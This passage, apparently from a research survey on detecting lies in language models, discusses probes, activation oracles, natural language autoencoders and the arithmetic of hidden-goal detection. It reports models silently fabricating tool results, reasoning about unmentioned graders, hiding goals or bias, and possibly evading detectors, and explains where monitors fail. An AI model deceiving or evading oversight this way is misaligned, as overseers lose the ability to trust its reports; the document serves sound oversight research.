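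| Compare a frozen probe with a refitted one | A change that comes only from fitting a new probe | Which probe is right if they disagree |
| Fit the probe on contexts where the candidates disagree | A probe that follows only the prescribed answer | Whether the model uses the information |
| Test the model's behaviour under challenge | A claim that the model drops as soon as someone disputes it | A lie that the model has learned to defend |

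Two of these checks need planning before the edit. For one, the developer has to implant true facts alongside the false ones. The other uses a frozen probe, which needs activations from the original model. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model can do neither check and will have to rely more on the model's behaviour.

Scoring both facts is the easiest check. Also scoring some unrelated true and false statements helps show whether separability has dropped in general, which an overseer could otherwise mistake for dishonesty.

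Jayabahu's results show why an overseer should report frozen and refitted probes side by side. He compared 12 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair made the same model lie at nearly the same rate. The refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335 within a pair, while the frozen probe's differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs for which he had both scores.

Fitting on contexts where the candidates disagree also matters for probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions, like the Apollo probe. The training label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. With equal numbers of both instructions, Jayabahu calculates how often the instruction label matches actual lying as

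agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. If a model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is ½ × (0.98 + 0.90), or 0.94. The data then give the probe little reason to detect lying instead of the instruction. In a control experiment, Jayabahu found that probes could tell the two instructions apart even when the reply stated no value and so could not be a lie.

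A behavioural challenge has to test the model's belief without changing it. Cooney and colleagues suggest that an auditor can probably start the model's reply with "The answer is" without affecting what it believes, but including part of the answer might plant a new belief. Further training to stop a model from hiding something carries a similar risk if the training examples contain the hidden information.

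Challenges are still worthwhile because an internal reading taken beforehand can make a belief look better than it turns out to be. This happened with the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained on tagged facts.

A model that passes every check may still have learned to lie persistently, even when challenged. Practical tasks offer some protection, because to keep up the lie the model would have to use 450°F when writing the oven's code as well as when answering questions about cakes, but it could do that deliberately.

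### Readers that turn activations into text

Some newer tools describe an activation in words instead of giving it a score. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which researchers insert into its prompt. In one test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers ran a fine-tuned model and the original model on the same innocuous prompt, then gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The oracle identified that the fine-tuning involved risky financial advice.

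In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method needs no statements labelled true or false, so it avoids the problem of labels that fit several candidates equally well.

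The descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. When the model silently made up a result, the descriptions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as invented.

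Accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation but still wrongly explain what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same criticism and reports that a released autoencoder's descriptions reconstruct activations well above chance by conveying the gist.

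Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the problem by using an autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the judge might be no better than guessing at this task. The false claims concerned the content of the conversation, which a reader could check. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing, such as its plans.

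An overseer of the cake model needs to distinguish "the standard cake temperature of 450°F" from "a cake temperature of 450°F that the model knows is wrong." The two phrases have nearly the same gist and differ only in whether the model knows the temperature is wrong, which separates a lie from a sincere answer.

Bazzani and Mossing found that some auditing scores fell during longer training even as reconstruction improved. Performance also stopped improving early on their test of whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Rewarding accurate claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but only for claims that a judge could check against the text.

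Activation oracles have other weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers from that text, as any reader could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so they may fail to mention a concept present in the activation.

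These tools therefore have the same problem, although they can suggest possibilities that an overseer would not have thought to test. If a description mentioned doubt about 450°F, that would be a good reason to investigate further, but the absence of doubt would be only weak evidence that the model believes the figure.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

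The case for the weak hope is that overseers' ultimate goal is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications that learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically. The model might have planned to hide its bias, or it might have learned a reflex without being aware of the reason. An auditor would want to find the discrimination in either case, and a tool that responds to general misbehaviour could help even if the model never lied.

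The case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. A model that carries out a complicated plan undetected across many separate conversations probably needs to represent what it is trying to do. Evidence of what a model believes about its goals could also be more informative than a single harmful action, which might be a mistake the model will not repeat.

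A second invented example shows how much more the strong hope demands. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with the goal would know about it and deny it. The model denies having the goal, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate does not flag the denial. If d is the detection rate, the remaining probability is

P(goal | no flag) = 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.99]

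The probability falls from 20% to only about 19% with a 5% detection rate, but to about 6% with a 73.2% rate. The detection rate must be just over 79% to bring the probability below 5%, and 96% to bring it below 1%.

A flag from the same detector is much more informative. Even with 5% detection, it raises the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.008), or about 56%. A detector can therefore help an overseer decide what to investigate even when the absence of a flag provides almost no reassurance. Auditors who review a few hundred transcripts can also tolerate a higher false-alarm rate than a system that monitors millions, so they can set a lower threshold and catch more lies.

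For the strong hope, the overseer would have to show that a high detection rate on a test set also applies to the model in question, whose lies may differ from those in the test. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models with only a prompt often beat their fine-tuned detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lies, so a detector's success on its training tasks may be weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Pressure on a model to evade a detector could lower the rate further, and Cooney and colleagues did not test for this.

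Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall well short of the strong hope but that the weak hope remains plausible. The arithmetic supports both conclusions, provided that auditors using a detector under the weak hope do not treat unflagged answers as evidence of honesty.
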